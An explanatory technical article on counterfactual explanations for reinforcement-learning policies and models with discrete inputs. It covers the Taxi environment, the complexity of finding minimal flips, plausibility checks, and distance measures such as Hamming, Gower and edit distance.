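# Counterfactual explanations for policies and models with discrete inputs

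## What a counterfactual explanation of a policy is

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one output of a model by giving a slightly different input that would have led to another output. For example, a model that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000 and every other entry on the form had been the same. Checking this claim takes two runs of the model and no knowledge of its internals.

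The same idea applies to policies. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps each state of an environment to an action or to probabilities over actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard, and an action is a move available to the agent in that state. Most of the policies that researchers want to explain come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and people can learn very little from reading these policies' weights. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a given state that would have led the policy to another action.

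Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the idea for classifiers and gave the loan example. They had European data-protection law in mind and wanted explanations that would be useful to people subject to automated decisions. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play Atari video games. Their "counterfactual state" is a minimally changed game screen on which the agent takes a different action, such as shooting instead of moving right in Space Invaders. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, widened the definition so that an explanation can cover one action, a plan or a whole policy, and can change a feature of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among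 objectives, an outside event or a social expectation. Of the fifteen possible combinations, the existing methods they review all fall into the same one, in which state features change and one action flips. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes applications as confined to simplified settings such as gridworlds and Atari.

Gajcin and Dusparic think this one combination is too narrow, because an agent's action often belongs to a longer plan. They have a point about plans, but the objection is weaker for goals, at least once the policy has finished training, because its action then depends only on its input. If the input includes the goal, a counterfactual can change the goal like any other part of the input. If it doesn't, "had the agent followed another goal" describes a different policy.

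### Discrete states and the Taxi example

A factor is one variable of a state or input. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, a method for explaining single actions in discrete environments, sort factors into numerical ones, whose values have a meaningful order, and categorical ones, where two values are either equal or not. Discrete inputs come in several kinds:

- categories, such as an applicant's type of employment;
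- counts, such as the number of pregnancies in a medical record;
- grids and boards, where the content of each square is a factor;
- graphs, where a link between two nodes is present or absent;
- text, where each position holds one word out of a large vocabulary.

An income can change by as little as a pound, but the smallest change to a discrete input is one whole step, such as replacing a knight with a bishop. The analyst partly decides how to divide a state into factors, and Elashkin and Grumberg point out that different divisions give the same state different neighbours.

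The running example is *Taxi*, a small test environment in Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning. A taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid with four landmarks (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue). It has to pick up a passenger at one landmark and drop them off at another.

```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

The taxi can cross a colon but not a vertical bar. There are six actions: south, north, east, west, pick up and drop off. Each step costs 1 point, an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10, and a delivery earns 20. Four factors make up the state: the taxi's row and column (0 to 4 each, from the top left), the passenger's place (0 to 3 for the landmarks in the order above, 4 for "in the taxi") and the destination (0 to 3). That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states, which the environment encodes as single integers:

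((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

The integer is only a label, so the difference between two integers doesn't measure how similar the states are. States 99 and 100 differ in all four factors, while states 2 and 102 differ only in the taxi's row.

By Gymnasium's count, only 404 of the 500 states can occur. In 100 of the 500, the passenger is already at the destination, which normally means the episode is over. The other 400 can arise during an episode. Four of the 100 also occur, but only right after a successful delivery, when the taxi and passenger are both at the destination.

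### The formal problem

Write s for the original state, s′ for an altered state, π for the policy and d for a distance between states. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the problem in a form that needs only a change of letters to fit a policy:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s) and s′ ∈ P

Here P is the set of plausible states. An altered state is valid if it satisfies the first constraint, meaning that the policy itself, rather than a simpler substitute, returns another action there. It is plausible if it belongs to P. It is minimal if no valid and plausible state is closer to s.

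Minimality is a stronger property than closeness, because an altered state is minimal only if no nearer state in P is a flip. It therefore depends on both d and P. Shrinking P can only leave the nearest flip at the same distance or move it further away, and if P contains no flip, no explanation exists. There may also be more than one minimal flip, since distances between discrete states are often whole numbers and ties are common. The next two sections cover how to choose d and how fast the search grows with the number of factors.

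Elashkin and Grumberg tested the definition on a Taxi state in which the taxi and the passenger are both at Red and the destination is Yellow. This state is written (0, 0, 0, 2), or 2 in the integer code, and is one where a trained policy picks the passenger up. Fifteen states differ from it in a single factor. If the taxi is one square away, or the passenger is waiting at Green, the policy drives instead, so both alterations are valid and, at distance 1, minimal. The connected set of states around this one in which the policy still picks up has only three members, which differ only in destination. Since there are four destinations, changing to the fourth must also change the action. The fourth is almost certainly Red, because a competent policy has to pick the passenger up for Green and Blue too. But a passenger at Red whose destination is Red has already arrived. That state occurs only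 after an episode has ended, so this alteration is valid and minimal but describes a state in which the policy never has to act.

Whether such a flip counts as an explanation depends on P. Elashkin and Grumberg minimise over the whole state space and accept altered states that the agent could never reach. Karimi and colleagues list the plausibility constraint as optional. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) leaves plausibility out of the definition and treats it as an extra merit, measured by how realistic the altered input is among inputs with favourable outcomes. Wachter and colleagues were stricter, at least in principle. They considered it at least as important for the altered input to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the original. "Plausible" needs a qualifier each time, since a state can be well-formed but unreachable,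 or reachable but very unlikely. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish it from "feasible", which they use to mean that a person could carry out the change.

The line above describes an untargeted flip, because it allows any other action. A targeted flip replaces the first constraint with π(s′) = a′ for a particular action a′. "Why pick up rather than drive south?" is a targeted question, and each Taxi state has five of them, one for each alternative action. The untargeted explanation is the nearest of the targeted ones, so no targeted explanation can be closer. For a classifier with two classes, the targeted and untargeted explanations are the same.

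### The penalty form

Wachter and colleagues did not write the problem with constraints. For a model f with a numerical output, an original input x and a desired output y′, they solve

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If f(x′) differs from y′, the penalty grows without limit as λ increases, so for a large enough λ no such x′ can be the minimum when some other input hits the target. If f(x′) equals y′, the penalty is zero and only the distance remains. In theory, this is therefore the targeted problem without P. In practice, they fix λ, solve for x′ by gradient descent, raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. Because the descent can get stuck, they start from several random points and keep the best result. In their diabetes example, they asked for a risk score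 of 0.5 and reported altered inputs that scored 0.51.

Gradient descent moves in arbitrarily small steps, so it suits variables like income but not categories. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When they searched for the change that would bring a student to the average, their first version returned race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Capping the variable between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative numbers but left the fractions, so they ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This works, but the number of runs doubles with each two-valued variable, so twenty of them would need more than a million runs.

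### Policies that output probabilities

Many policies return a probability for each action, and the agent may then draw its action at random. The drawn action can therefore change even when the state doesn't, so a flip has to be defined in terms of the probabilities. Olson and colleagues count a flip to a′ when a′ is the most probable action. Because this yes-or-no rule provides no useful gradient for gradient descent, their search instead minimizes a penalty, the logarithm of one minus the probability of a′, which falls as a′ becomes more likely. A lower penalty does not guarantee that a′ is the most probable action, so one still has to check the final result against the original rule.

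When there are only two outcomes, a threshold on the model's score can also define the favourable one. For example, *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* counts a prediction as favourable if the score reaches a set value.

Under either rule, a flip can be a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by sampling from their probabilities. If the leading action falls from 51% to 49%, the other action overtakes it and the change counts as a flip, but the agent behaves almost as before. A fall from 95% to 55% changes its behaviour a great deal without causing a flip. The probabilities are therefore worth reporting alongside the flip. Unless a source specifies another rule, a flip here means a change in the most probable action.

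### Changing the input and changing the past

A counterfactual explanation of a policy describes how the agent's action would change if the state were different. In reinforcement learning, "counterfactual" can also refer to how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), for example, starts from a recorded run and looks for an alternative, with at most k changed actions, that would have turned out better. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) looks for the fewest changed actions that still secure a required reward in the worst case, given what the data leave uncertain about the environment.

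The two require different knowledge. Taxi has an optional rain setting, in which the cab goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Suppose the cab headed south and slipped. Where it would have ended up if it had headed west depends on whether the same slip would have affected a westward move. To answer, one has to infer the hidden chance event from what happened, then replay the step with that event and the westward move. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) calls this a hindsight query and shows that conditional probabilities, which reinforcement learning usually relies on, are not enough to answer it.

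Computing π(s′) requires none of this, because a trained, deterministic policy has no hidden chance event to infer. One feeds in the other state and reads off the action. Gajcin and Dusparic place counterfactual explanations on the top rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", above association and intervention. For explanations that change only the input, this placement overstates what the computation involves.

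The factors can also affect each other, and then an explanation may make poor advice. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. The nearest inputs that would get the loan have either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising the salary to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two changes together are enough. Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice should come from a search over actions and their consequences, and *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) takes the same position.

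Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal structure because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person. Also, one use of their explanations is to find mistakes in the data, and those mistakes need not follow any causal link. This is a good defence when someone wants to debug a policy rather than follow its advice. The network accepts any combination of factors that its input format allows, and its response to s′ is a fact about the network whether or not s′ could actually occur.

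## Why the search is hard when inputs are discrete

With discrete inputs, gradient descent can lead to values that no real input has, such as the fractional race values that Wachter and colleagues ran into. A neural network typically receives a discrete factor in one-hot form, as a row of numbers with a 1 in the position of the current value and 0 everywhere else. Taxi's passenger factor has five values, so it becomes five numbers, and a passenger waiting at Red is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network's arithmetic works on any five numbers, so a gradient step can lead to, say, (0.8, 0.3, 0, −0.1, 0). The network returns an action for this input too, even though it matches none of the factor's five values.

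One might let the search run through such fractional inputs and round at the end. Rounding can undo the flip, though, and two factors are enough to show it. Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, each down (0) or up (1), and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. A small network predicts the light from the switches a and b by computing the score

a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

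and answering "on" if the score is at least 0.9. It is right on all four real inputs, with a score of 1 when one switch is up and 0 otherwise. Start with both switches down. The gradient of the score is (1, 1), so the search raises both switches together, and at (0.45, 0.45) the answer changes to "on". Rounding gives (0, 0), the original input, where the light is off. If the search goes slightly further, to (0.52, 0.52), the score is 0.96 and the answer is still "on", but now rounding gives (1, 1), where the light is off again. The real flips are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the search passes between them.

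Here the gradient correctly predicts that raising either switch alone would add 1 to the score. It is wrong only about raising both, because the effect of one switch depends on the other. So a gradient can suggest which single changes to try first, as long as one then checks them by running the model on whole values.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) met this obstacle in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, when they looked for small changes to Go positions that would mislead strong Go programs. Because the board is discrete, they could not apply gradient-based methods directly and faced a large combinatorial search. Evolutionary methods, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate inputs and keep the best, are the most popular choice for categorical factors in general, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*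 (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026). These methods usually return a valid altered input but don't guarantee that it is the nearest to the original.

### Counting the candidates

The simplest exact method is to try every altered input with one change, then every one with two, and so on until the output flips. The first flip is then minimal under the Hamming distance, which is the number of factors on which two inputs differ. With n factors of m values each, the number of altered inputs within k changes is

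Σ (i = 1 to k) C(n, i) × (m − 1)^i

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i factors out of n, and each chosen factor has m − 1 other values.

The table gives the number of inputs that differ from the original by exactly the stated number of changes. For chess, each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. For text, the sentence has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the vocabulary has 50,000. The Taxi column uses the Taxi environment's factors, which have four or five values each.

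| Factors changed | Taxi | Chessboard | 20-token sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 768 | 999,980 |
| 2 | 84 | 290,304 | about 475 billion |
| 3 | 208 | 71,995,392 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Suppose a chess policy can evaluate 10,000 positions a second. Checking every one-square change to a position takes less than a tenth of a second, every two-square change half a minute, and every three-square change two hours. There are about 13 billion four-square changes, which take 15 days to check. At the same speed, checking every pair of replacements in the sentence takes a year and a half, even without insertions or deletions. Taxi, however, is small enough that brute force is the sensible method.

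Many of the chess candidates are invalid, such as boards with no king. A brute-force search still has to generate each one before rejecting it, unless it can use the rules of chess to skip whole groups.

### Is there a flip within k changes?

These counts show only that brute force is slow. A better algorithm might find the nearest flip without trying every candidate, and for some models one exists. Complexity theorists usually ask whether, given a model, an input and a number k, there is a flip within k changes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls this question "minimum change required". Finding the nearest flip also answers this question, so the search is at least as hard as the question.

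An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which here includes the size of the model. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. The flip question belongs to NP for any model that runs in polynomial time, because the altered input is a proof that one can check by counting the changes and running the model. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would mean that P equals NP, which most specialists believe is false.

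Artelt, Olsen and Tierney collected the known results on how hard the search is. Almost all of these results assume binary factors, but the hardness results also apply to models that accept factors with more values, since binary factors are the simplest case.

| Model | Is there a flip within k changes? |
|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial |
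| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour model on binary inputs | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Additive tree ensemble | NP-hard |

A perceptron multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the constant is 5 and the binary input is (1, 0, 1), which gives a total of 6. Changing the second factor lowers the total by 5, changing the first lowers it by 3, and changing the third raises it by 2. Changing only the second factor leaves a total of 1, and changing the first as well leaves −2, so the nearest flip takes two changes. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that ranking single changes by their effect on the total always works, because the changes don't interact and the best set of k changes is therefore the k best single changes. With more than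 two values per factor, one would rank the best replacement for each factor in the same way.

Decision trees are also easy to search, because each leaf has one output and one path of tests leading to it. The distance to the nearest flip is the smallest number of tests that the original input fails on the path to any leaf with a different output. Barceló and colleagues compute this from the leaves upwards, in time proportional to the size of the tree. Their algorithm also covers free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin.

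Searching for counterfactuals is hard for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, because these networks can reproduce any logical formula. On binary inputs, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not" and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "and". Barceló and colleagues used this to encode Vertex Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes an endpoint of every edge. Their network has one binary input per vertex and outputs 1 exactly when the vertices whose inputs are 1 touch every edge. The original input is all zeros, which gives an output of 0, so changing the output by flipping at most k inputs is equivalent to finding a cover of at most k vertices.

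If k is fixed in advance, brute force already takes polynomial time. For example, the number of two-factor changes grows only with the square of n. The search becomes hard when k grows with the size of the problem. Even so, an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in k would be preferable to one that takes on the order of n^k steps. Vertex Cover has such an algorithm, with a running time of about 2^k times the size of the graph. For ReLU networks with weights of limited precision, Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no such algorithm exists, and the evidence is stronger for deeper networks. They place the problem in a hierarchy of classes that theorists believe get strictly harder. If that belief is right, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

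### The effect of discreteness alone

Neural networks and trees differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of discreteness. Nearest-neighbour models, which give an input the majority label of its closest few training examples, allow a cleaner comparison. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) showed that for continuous inputs, straight-line distance and any fixed number of neighbours, one can find an input with a different label within a given distance, if one exists, in polynomial time. The inputs closer to one example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs with a given label form a manageable number of flat-sided regions. A standard optimization method finds the nearest point of each region.

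On binary inputs, the Hamming distance equals the square of the straight-line distance, so switching between them changes neither an input's neighbours nor the flat boundaries of the regions. But the nearest point of a region may have fractional coordinates, and the search must now find the nearest point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which is NP-complete. The model and the data are the same in both versions, so the problem becomes hard only because fractional inputs are excluded.

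The search can also be hard when inputs are continuous. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the problem is NP-complete even for a single neighbour and a training set of one positive and one negative example.

### Approximate answers and 3-SAT

Even an approximate answer can be hard to find, though it may be just as useful as the best one, for example if it takes four or five changes to flip the output instead of three. An algorithm approximates within a factor c if the objective value of its answer is never more than c times the smallest possible. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves even a factor of 2^p(n) for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. Their result applies to the penalty form of the problem (squared error plus weighted distance) with binary inputs, and it holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer,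 additive tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, another standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "not x₁, or x₂, or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network for a given formula has

- two binary inputs for each variable, one meaning "true" and the other "false";
- one hidden unit for each clause, which outputs 0 if at least one of the clause's three inputs is 1, and a large number M if none is;
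- one hidden unit for each variable, which outputs M if both of its inputs are 1, because a variable cannot be both true and false;
- an output that adds up the hidden units.

The output is 0 if the input describes a solution to the formula and at least M otherwise. If both inputs for a variable are 0, the variable can take either value. The original input is all zeros and the target output is 0.

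If the formula has a solution, that solution has no error, so its cost is only its distance from the original. The best possible cost is therefore at most D, the largest possible distance. An algorithm with the promised factor must then return an input that costs at most 2^p(n) × D. Artelt and colleagues choose M so that M² is larger than this. Every input that isn't a solution costs at least M², so the algorithm has to return a solution and would therefore solve 3-SAT. For tree ensembles, they replace each clause's hidden unit with a small tree. For nearest-neighbour models, they use eight training examples per clause, one for each way of setting its three variables.

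The exponential factor comes from M, and a larger M would give a larger factor. The proof uses distance only in requiring that D not grow too fast. The hardness comes entirely from finding any input at all that produces the target output.

### When a flip is already known

Finding a state where the policy takes another action is often easier in practice than in the 3-SAT construction. A trained policy takes different actions in different states, so a recording of a few episodes usually contains such a state. In the 3-SAT construction, that state would be a solution to the formula, so the hardness proof doesn't apply when one is already known.

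A known flip also gives a crude guarantee. Under the Hamming distance, it differs from the original in at most n factors and the nearest flip differs in at least one, so the known flip is at most n times as far from the original as the nearest. On a chessboard, that ratio is at most 64, which is poor but far from exponential. Targeted explanations benefit less often, because the recording must contain the particular action in question, and a good policy may almost never take it.

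Finding the nearest flip remains hard even when some flip is easy to find. In the Vertex Cover network, setting every input to 1 always produces a flip, because the set of all vertices covers every edge. Finding the nearest flip is still as hard as Vertex Cover.

Finding a close approximation is also hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with n neurons can guarantee an answer much closer than ln n times the minimum distance. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7. This kind of limit remains even when a flip is already known. If the "edges" in the Vertex Cover network can join more than two vertices, the network encodes the set-cover problem. Setting every input to 1 is still a flip, but the best guarantee a polynomial-time algorithm can give is a logarithmic factor, unless P = NP.

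Recorded states show whether a counterfactual explanation exists and give the search a starting point, but they don't make it easy to show that a change that flips the output is minimal.

### The cost of a plausibility check

A plausibility check is a rule, program or learned model that decides whether an altered input is plausible. Adding one can make the search harder, even though it reduces the number of acceptable candidates. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved this in *Hard to Explain* for checks that separate inputs resembling the training data from those that don't (off-distribution inputs). When the check is a ReLU network, the flip question becomes NP-complete even if the model is a perceptron or a decision diagram.

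Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 on the original input and 0 on every other input. Any change to the input then flips the output, so the nearest plausible flip is the nearest other input that the plausibility check accepts. If the check is a ReLU network, finding that input is NP-complete, even though the model is simple. In practice, the check often has to be more complex than the model. Amir and colleagues give the example of images of the digits 0 and 1, where a small decision tree may be enough to tell the digits apart, but recognizing that an image shows neither may take a deep generative network.

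Amir and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete even when the model and the plausibility check are both just perceptrons. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks for a given number of entries from a list that add up to exactly T. Each factor stands for one entry, and changing the factor chooses that entry. The model's output flips if the chosen entries add up to at least T, and the check rejects totals above T, so the total must be exactly T for a plausible flip. The search would be easy with either perceptron alone. The hardness result depends on large or very precise weights. If all the weights are small whole numbers, the problem becomes manageable because one can tabulate the totals that each number of changes can reach.

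This difficulty does not arise for decision trees. Amir and colleagues point out that a tree-shaped model and a tree-shaped check can be merged into a single tree without a blowup in size, so the search still takes polynomial time.

The check can also be a finite list of recorded inputs. The search then runs the policy on each entry and keeps the nearest one with a different action. For a million recorded chess positions, this takes a million runs of the policy and 64 million comparisons between squares, whatever kind of model the policy is. At 10,000 positions a second, the runs take under two minutes. This is consistent with the hardness theorem because the length of the list counts towards the size of the problem. Searching a network without such a list is hard because even a modest network can accept more inputs than anyone could write down. However, a list can leave out close counterfactuals.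 The nearest recorded input with a different action may be many changes away, even when a plausible one that nobody recorded is only one change away.

### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, an NP-completeness result rules out a fast algorithm that is correct for every model in the class and every input. It doesn't establish how long the search takes for one trained policy in one state. The hard networks in the proofs above encode logical formulas in their weights, and training may never produce similar networks. Barceló and colleagues in 2020, Amir and colleagues, and Artelt and colleagues all mention this limitation.

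Some evidence suggests that real cases can be much easier. In one example from Barceló and colleagues in 2025, the smallest change that flips a nearest-neighbour model's label for an image from 4 to 9 alters 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels. There are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 pixels from 784, too many to check one by one. Yet general-purpose solvers for logical formulas and integer programs found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of factors and thousands of examples. Those tests used a single neighbour, though exact solvers also work on some other kinds of model.

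Experiments in Go suggest that one or two changes can often flip a policy's choice. Lan and colleagues added one or two stones that made no real difference to the position and looked for cases where the program then chose a clearly worse move. With two stones, they succeeded on over 90% of their test cases against the neural networks alone. When KataGo, a widely used Go program, looked ahead with 50 simulations per move, they succeeded in 58% of a set of recorded games. Their search was usually more than 100 times faster than brute force. A flip only requires a different move, not a worse one, so flips within two changes should be at least as common in those games.

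In a board game, worst-case hardness matters little when one or two changes are enough to flip the policy's output, because brute force would find them. The search takes a lot of computation when the nearest flip needs many changes, but an explanation that changes ten squares at once would be hard for a person to use anyway. Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can rule out the closest flips, leaving only those that need many changes.

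Artelt and colleagues argue that researchers should often settle for a reasonably good explanation instead of the closest one, and they call for more average-case analysis. They also recommend looser formulations such as the penalty form, although their theorems show that it is just as hard in the worst case. A search that stops early can show that an altered input flips the output but not that the alteration is minimal, because it hasn't ruled out every closer candidate.

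## Measuring how similar two discrete states are

Whether an altered state is minimal depends on the distance used, and two sensible distances can pick different explanations for the same action. In the earlier Taxi example, the taxi and the passenger are both at Red and the destination is Yellow. Moving the taxi one square south or moving the passenger to Green would each stop a competent policy from picking up the passenger. Each change alters one factor, so the two altered states are equally close when distance is the number of changed factors. But the taxi can reach the first state in one action, while reaching the second takes eighteen.

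Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, define a distance function as a rule that gives every pair of items a number of at least 0, or infinity. It must give 0 for an item compared with itself and the same number in both directions. A distance function is a metric if, in addition, only identical items are at distance 0 and going through a third item is never shorter than going directly. Some useful distances between states break one of these last two conditions. For example, if different states can be at distance 0, the nearest counterfactual state can look nothing like the original.

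### Hamming distance

For states with factors x₁, …, xₙ and x′₁, …, x′ₙ, the Hamming distance is

d(s, s′) = Σⱼ [xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ]

where the bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. It needs no information beyond the list of factors, and a reader can check it by eye.

Counting the factors that differ between two states treats all changes as equally large. In Taxi, moving the taxi one square south and moving it four squares south both count as 1. In chess, with one factor per square, removing a queen changes one square and advancing a pawn changes two, so removing the queen counts as the smaller change. One can multiply each term by a weight, but then one has to justify the weights.

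Many flips can also tie under the Hamming distance. Of the 15 states that differ from the Taxi example in one factor, 13 are flips for a competent policy: eight with the taxi elsewhere in the same row or column, four with the passenger elsewhere and one with the destination changed to Red. All 13 are minimal, so the Hamming distance can't rank them.

### Ordered factors and categories together

Elashkin and Grumberg consider the Hamming distance inadequate for states that mix numbers and categories. Their hybrid distance adds up the sizes of the numerical changes (the Manhattan distance) and the number of changed categories:

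d(s, s′) = Σ over numerical factors |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + Σ over categorical factors [xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ]

In Taxi, row and column are numerical, while the passenger's place and the destination are categories. The distance is therefore

|row − row′| + |column − column′| + [passenger ≠ passenger′] + [destination ≠ destination′]

Moving the taxi four squares now counts as a distance of 4. The example state has nine neighbours at distance 1, down from 15, and seven of the nine are flips.

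The formula gives one step on an ordered factor the same weight as any change of category. This is tolerable in Taxi but works badly on a loan form. If income is in pounds, raising it from £30,000 to £45,000 adds 15,000 to the distance, while changing the type of employment adds 1. A search would change every category on the form before changing the income. Recording the same incomes in thousands of pounds reduces the 15,000 to 15.

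Some factors are cyclic, so they are neither ordered nor plain categories. In MiniGrid, a family of small gridworlds, the agent faces one of four directions, and Elashkin and Grumberg treat the direction as a category for simplicity. This makes opposite directions as far apart as adjacent ones, although the agent needs two turns to reverse. Coding the directions as 0 to 3 and subtracting would be worse, because it puts 0 and 3 at a distance of 3 when they are one turn apart. The natural measure is the number of turns the agent needs, min(|x − x′|, 4 − |x − x′|).

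Gower's distance, named after the statistician John Gower, deals with the problem of units. It divides each numerical difference by the factor's range Rⱼ and averages over all n factors:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) × ( Σ over numerical factors |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / Rⱼ + Σ over categorical factors [xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ] )

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In Taxi, rows and columns have a range of 4, so moving the taxi one square gives a distance of 1/16 and moving the passenger gives 1/4. The seven-way tie disappears, and the only minimal flips move the taxi one square south or one square east.

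Gower's formula makes an assumption that is hard to justify. It counts any change of category as equal to moving a number from one end of its range to the other, so states that differ in a category look far apart. The range is also sensitive to outliers. If incomes in the data run from £20,000 to £120,000, a rise of £15,000 is 0.15 of the range. If one applicant earning £1,020,000 joins the data, the same rise is 0.015 of the range, and explanations for everyone else shift towards changing income.

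### Categories that predict similar outcomes

All three formulas make any two different categories equally far apart. The value difference metric instead compares how often each category goes with each outcome. For two values u and v of the same factor, a common version is

d(u, v) = Σ over outcomes c of |P(c | u) − P(c | v)|

Suppose 90% of salaried borrowers repay their loans, 85% of the self-employed and 40% of the unemployed. The distance between salaried and self-employed is |0.90 − 0.85| + |0.10 − 0.15| = 0.1, and the distance between salaried and unemployed is 1.0. Under this measure, an explanation that changes "salaried" to "self-employed" makes a small change.

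Wilson and Martinez point out in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* that this metric largely ignores continuous factors, so one has to cut them into bands first. They proposed three distances that handle both discrete and continuous factors. In experiments on 48 applications, these gave better classification on average than three older distances when the data contained both kinds. The experiments tested classification, which benefits when inputs with the same outcome are close together, but the reader of an explanation also needs the two inputs to look similar.

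The two aims can conflict. If students and pensioners both repay 70% of the time, they are at distance 0, yet any reader would see turning a student into a pensioner as a change. The metric is also computed one factor at a time, so it misses the effects of combinations. In the staircase example, where the light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, suppose the four settings are equally common. The light is on half the time whether a given switch is up or down, so "up" and "down" are at distance 0. All four settings are therefore at distance 0 from each other, even though flipping either switch always changes the light.

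### Sequences and graphs

Comparing sequences position by position works poorly when their lengths differ or when one has an extra item near the start. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of one sequence and the first j of the other. Then

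D(i, j) = min( D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + [item i ≠ item j] )

The three options are deleting an item, inserting one, and substituting one (or keeping it, if the items match). The table shows the calculation for "not a good film" and "a bad film". The first row counts the insertions needed when starting from an empty sequence, and the first column counts the deletions needed to end with one.

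| | (nothing) | a | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| not | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| good | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| film | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right entry shows that the edit distance is 2, from deleting "not" and replacing "good" with "bad". Comparing the phrases position by position, with a blank at the end of the shorter one, gives 4 because the shared words have shifted position. But edit distance doesn't measure meaning. "Not a good film" and "a bad film" mean much the same thing but are two edits apart, while "a good film" means the opposite of "not a good film" and is only one edit from it.

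Recorded runs of a system are sequences too, and Parreaux and colleagues describe a case where the result depends on how one compares them. A driver heads north on a highway with three exits, takes the second, exit B, and drives straight east through a town into a traffic jam on access road B. To decide whether taking exit B caused the driver to meet the jam, they check whether all of the most similar routes that avoid exit B also avoid the jam. If similarity means having the same heading at as many steps as possible, the most similar routes take exit A or exit C and then go straight east. Neither meets the jam, so exit B counts as a cause.

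Under prefix distance, two routes are closer the longer they match from the start. The route through exit A is then no longer among the closest, since it leaves the highway too early. Every route that continues north past exit B is equally close, whatever it does later. If just one of these routes turns back south and ends up on access road B, exit B is no longer a cause. Parreaux and colleagues prove that checking causes of this kind takes polynomial time under the Hamming, prefix and edit distances, so there is little reason to choose among them based on speed.

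A similar measure for graphs is graph edit distance, the smallest total cost of adding, deleting and relabelling nodes and links to turn one graph into the other. If both graphs have the same nodes and only links can change, this is the Hamming distance over possible links. Otherwise one must first work out which nodes correspond, and computing the distance is NP-hard in general. If a search builds its candidates by editing the original graph, the total cost of those edits is an upper bound on the distance.

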